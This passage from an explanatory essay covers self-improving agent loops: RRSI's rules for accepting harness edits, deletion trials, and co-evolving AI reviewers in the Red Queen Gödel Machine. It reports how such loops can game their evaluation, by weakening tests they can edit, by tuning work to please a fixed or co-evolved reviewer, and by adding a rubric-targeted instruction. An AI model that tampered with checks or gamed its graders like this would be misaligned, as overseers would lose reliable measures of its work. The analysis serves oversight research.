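The four programs with 1, 19, 21 and 39 nodes had a covariance of 4.75 between size and fitness, and the variance of their sizes is 181. The penalty is therefore 4.75/181, or about 0.026 per node. Some adjusted scores would be negative, but adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the covariance. With a constant that restores the original mean fitness, the scores are 0.50, 1.03, 0.97 and 0.50, and the expected mean size stays at 20 instead of rising to 26.3.

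The one-node program, which solves nothing, is now about as likely to become a parent as the 39-node program, which works. The correction holds the expected mean size constant from one generation to the next, whether or not the extra nodes in larger programs are useful. Individual programs can still grow, and parts can still become dependent on each other without increasing the total size. Poli and McPhee can also make the mean size follow a target that rises and falls, but somebody has to choose the target.

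### Rules for a loop with one current version

A loop that keeps a single harness has no spread of sizes from which to calculate a covariance. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of rules for this case. The name stands for regularized recursive self-improvement. In machine learning, regularization means restraints that stop a system from fitting its training data too closely. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the tasks and proposed the edits to its harness, with two candidates per round.

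The first restraint is a shrinking edit budget. In round *t* of *T*, a candidate may combine at most

*b* = *b*<sub>min</sub> + (*b*<sub>max</sub> − *b*<sub>min</sub>) × ½ × (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

edits, taken as a whole number. In the run on legal tasks, the budget started at three, fell to two halfway through and ended at one. Small bundles make it easier to see which edit helped, and fewer useless edits can ride along with a useful one. But the budget counts edits, not lines, so a single edit can still carry useless code.

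A critic model reads each candidate's code changes before the candidate is tested. It rejects candidates that contain names, answers or logic specific to the benchmark, or code that does nothing. In the coding run, it rejected only one of 38 candidates, and the reason was that the edit changed a different component from the one it declared.

The noise floor comes from testing the unchanged harness repeatedly to see how much its score varies. In the coding run, which used 89 tasks with two attempts each, the resulting noise band δ was three passes out of 178, or 1.7 points. A candidate must score at least

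*S*\* − δ

where *S*\* is the best score so far. If a candidate only had to come within δ of the current version, ten small losses could add up to a large one.

A candidate whose gain Δ*S* exceeds δ must also satisfy a cost rule:

Δ*C* ≤ β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × Δ*S*

where Δ*C* is the relative increase in tokens. With the coding run's values, β<sub>0</sub> = 0.10 and β<sub>1</sub> = 44.5, each extra pass buys 25% more tokens on top of a basic 10%. A gain of seven passes therefore allows an increase of 185%, and a candidate with that gain got through with 130%. Xia and colleagues chose these values to admit the best early candidates and refuse marginal ones. The exchange rate thus reflects what early improvements happened to cost, not what four extra points are worth to anybody.

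When the gain is no larger than δ, a different rule applies. The candidate must satisfy

*w*<sub>s</sub> × Δ*S* − *w*<sub>c</sub> × Δ*C* + *w*<sub>n</sub> × ν > 0

The weights *w* are fixed in advance. ν is the number of kinds of structural component (tools, skills, memory and subagents) that the candidate touches and no earlier winning candidate has touched. For coding, *w*<sub>s</sub> is zero, so a small gain doesn't count, and the candidate has to save tokens or try a new kind of component. One candidate in the first round gained three passes but used 26.1% more tokens, and it failed.

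Finally, the loop tracks which components have produced no measured gain in the last four or five rounds and lists them for the proposer to delete. A deletion has to pass the same tests as any other edit, so this removes useless parts only if nothing has come to depend on them. Deleting the bracket-repair function would lower the score by 15 points, which is more than the noise floor, so the deletion would be rejected. The bonus for new kinds of component can also let in a few parts with no proven benefit, and these provide the excess capacity that CNE requires.

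### What the rules bought

Xia and colleagues removed the restraints on proposals, the restraints on acceptance, or both. This table gives the scores on the 120 legal tasks used for selection and the average on three other benchmarks of office work, with the tokens per attempt in millions:

| Version | Legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
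| No restraints | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| No proposal restraints | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No acceptance restraints | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Without restraints, the loop more than doubled its token use and gained 3.4 points on the tasks it was selecting for, but only 0.6 points on other benchmarks. RRSI gained 3.9 points on those other benchmarks with about a third fewer tokens. The acceptance rules did the most to limit token use, which rose by almost half without them. The experiment removed rules in groups, so it can't show how much any single rule contributed. A second RRSI run from the same start reached 43.7 on the other benchmarks, so luck in the search probably doesn't explain RRSI's gain.

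The final harnesses suggest that the extra tokens went to standing instructions. An earlier method, Test-Time Harness Evolution, had accumulated about 8,500 words of them. About 1,000 of those words applied only to marked-up versions of legal documents, yet the model had to read them on every task. That harness ended 1.7 points below its starting point on the other benchmarks. RRSI had accepted four of 32 candidate edits, and all four were checks that the agent runs before it finishes.

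### A hundred useless edits

If a loop accepts 100 edits that each add 1% to its cost and bring no benefit, the cost is multiplied by 1.01<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.7. The noise floor doesn't stop these edits, because the score doesn't fall. The cost rule doesn't stop them either, because its basic allowance of 10% covers each 1% increase. The rule for gains inside the noise band does stop them, because an edit with no gain, a higher cost and no new kind of component has a negative total.

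Some useless edits still pass by chance. If one in 20 scores above the band, the cost rule accepts it, so about five of the 100 edits are kept and cost rises by 5% instead of 170%.

This assumes the loop can measure a 1% increase in token use. If token use typically varies by half its average from run to run, a comparison of two sets of 178 runs has a standard error of about 5%. A 1% increase would then look like a decrease about 43% of the time. RRSI has a noise band for scores but none for token use, so around 43 of the useless edits would survive and token use would rise by about half. Requiring a clear decrease in token use would fix this.

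The rule's drawback is that it rejects many small improvements. Suppose 20 edits each raise the true score by one point and the cost by 1%. With the same noise in the scores and an exact measure of cost, the loop would keep only about five, because the rest would not clear the 1.7-point band. A loop that accepted any higher score would keep about 17 of them, along with 50 of the 100 useless edits.

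Which loop does better depends on how many of the proposals are useful and how much people mind the cost. To select for human value, either loop needs effects larger than the noise, which requires bigger changes or more precise tests. A more precise score for the wrong thing would only make the applicant-ranking agent more reliable at a useless task.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A score should also hold up on tasks the loop has never used. Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four earlier methods, all of which beat it on the legal tasks used for selection, with scores of up to 93.0. On 40 new legal tasks, the five methods were almost level, between 88.5 and 89.2. RRSI had a clear lead only on the other benchmarks, where it averaged 43.6 and the others 38.0 to 40.6. The new tasks therefore also need to be of a different kind from those used for selection.

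Meta-Harness, the strongest of the earlier methods on the legal tasks, had added a standing instruction describing how a strict rubric would grade the work. This instruction helps with legal grading but does little for an agent whose client wants something else.

A higher score can also come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues compared harness revision with simpler ways of using a similar budget. Revision did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it beat the search baseline by 11% in EdgeBench games. Without such a comparison, people might credit a complicated harness with gains that repeated attempts could also have produced.

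Testing on fresh tasks can show that an improvement is general without showing that anyone wants it. Language models judged the results on all three office benchmarks, so a harness could score higher by writing in a style the judges prefer. RRSI's engineering results are better evidence because simulators graded them. On a benchmark not used for selection, RRSI's score rose from 17.7 to 22.0, a gain of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 12.1).

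### Deleting on a schedule

Many small burdens are easier to detect together. Removing 20 useless additions that each add 1% to the total burden would reduce it by about 18%, well above a 5% standard error. A loop could therefore delete a random group of old additions every 20 rounds and restore them only if the score fell. RRSI's pruning is a weaker form of this.

Deletion trials can remove something valuable if the tests rarely need it. Suppose a check stops an agent from erasing a user's files, and the danger arises once in 10,000 runs. There is a 98% chance that the danger never arises in 178 test runs, so the check seems unnecessary. To keep it, people would have to write a test that creates the danger or mark the check as something the loop can't delete. Rare harms need this protection most because they barely affect an ordinary test score.

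### Judgement outside the loop

If a loop can edit its own tests, the easiest way for it to improve its results may be to weaken the tests. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. This prevents tampering, but the loop can still learn to exploit a test it cannot edit.

People can also intervene while a loop is running. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) built an interface that lets experts suggest changes to evolving programs, merge promising ones and ban unproductive lines. They first interviewed eight engineers and researchers, who each explored a run of just 50 programs in an existing tool. One participant said of the information on the screen that "none of it helps me understand". An expert on the team had been pasting code into ChatGPT to find out what the code did.

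In a study with 12 participants, the new interface improved understanding and reduced mental workload. This is useful evidence about oversight, but it doesn't establish that the programs became more valuable. The interface also relies on explanations written by a language model. If those are wrong, experts outside the loop would be basing their decisions on faulty information from inside it. They would therefore need to check some programs directly, especially where a model is used to select which programs are interesting enough to show them.

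### When the evaluators evolve too

A loop can outgrow a fixed evaluator, even though a fixed one seems safer than one that changes along with the work it judges. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote papers for an AI reviewer. When the reviewer stayed the same, it ended up accepting all 75 papers in the writer's final validation set, although people had accepted only half of the papers in the human dataset. Because it accepted every paper, its verdicts could no longer be used to tell better papers from worse ones.

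The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore lets the reviewers evolve as well. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. A writer and a reviewer that evolve together could come to agree on papers that nobody else wants. To limit this risk, Iacob and colleagues use an anchor, a fixed set of human papers with known decisions. The search runs in epochs, and a single frozen reviewer judges the writers' papers throughout each one. A challenger can replace that reviewer only at the end of an epoch, and only if it scores better on the anchor. The program then discards the scores that depended on the old reviewer.

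Let *Q* be a reviewer's true score on the anchor. If every measured score is within η of the true one, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

A replacement is always better on the anchor than the reviewer it displaces if measurement is exact, but it could be up to eight points worse if each measurement can be off by up to four points.

Being better on the anchor doesn't guarantee good judgement of what the loop produces. The most accurate reviewer in the experiments, from a comparison search, agreed with 88% of the human decisions. Yet it accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding its successors for rejecting them:

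score = ½ × *p*<sub>+</sub> + ¼ × *p*<sub>−</sub> + ¼ × *r*

Here *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub> are the reviewer's accuracy on human papers that people accepted and rejected, and *r* is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores only 0.5. The reviewer selected this way accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI papers. Its accuracy was 80%, down from the previous reviewer's 84%, but with 100 papers the standard error is about four points.

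The weakness is *r*, which treats every rejection of a collected paper as correct even though nobody had read those papers, so a reviewer that accepted a good one would lose credit. The writers that evolved with these reviewers had 40.5% of their papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the comparison search. But no human experts judged the papers, so this is mainly evidence that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers.

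The coding experiment is more informative because tests could show whether a reviewer was right. Seven reviewers replaced the initial one in succession. Each of the first six, including one that had scored well above its predecessors on the anchor, accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests. The seventh accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of those that passed.

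The best coding agent from this search solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search without the evolving reviewer. The search had produced this agent well before the strict reviewer took over, so good reviewing probably explains little of the two-task lead. Most accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so some edits made for one may have helped the other.

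These results are evidence against a rule that evaluators must never change. It would be better to require that the loop cannot alter the human judgements used to choose evaluators, and that people keep adding judgements of the loop's newest work. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to the decisions it contains. New samples of human judgements would help with both problems and need not be large. The most accurate reviewer accepted 45% of human papers and at least 64% of AI papers. With 100 papers of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, small enough to detect a 19-point gap. People would still have to read the AI papers to decide whether the higher acceptance rate was a mistake.

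### Leaving some slack

Strict selection can also remove things that would have become useful later. *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, a book chapter on evolving neural networks, argues that nature produces creative solutions with large populations, weak selection and many neutral mutations. Variety can then persist without an immediate benefit and may help when conditions change. Artificial evolution has mostly used small populations and strong selection because computing power was scarce, but the chapter suggests that this may no longer be necessary.

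A related reason for patience comes from the search method behind the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. The program therefore chooses parents by the pooled success rate of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and its whole lineage solves 40 of 100, while another solves 10 of 20 and its lineage solves 70 of 100. Selection on the agents' own scores would favour the first, even though the second has the more productive lineage.

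Occasional mass deletion can also favour adaptability. In an experiment the chapter describes, simulated individuals, each with an inherited chance of moving, spread across a 401-by-401 grid. Occasional extinctions left only five random survivors each time. Individuals more likely to move refilled the grid faster, so their descendants were more likely to survive the next extinction, and the population became about 50% more evolvable than one without extinctions. In a similar test with simulated walking robots, extinctions eventually led to more varied behaviour. Both experiments measured variety, though, and a robot can end up in an unusual place without doing anything useful.

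The best place for slack is an archive, like the one that keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's lower-scoring ancestors. RRSI allows a little slack in its proposals. If the score hasn't risen by more than the noise band in three rounds, one of the two candidates must try a kind of component that the loop hasn't tested before. A larger archive would allow more slack. Storing 100 variants takes almost no resources, but testing each of them on 178 runs would require 17,800 runs before anyone knew which ones were worth building on.
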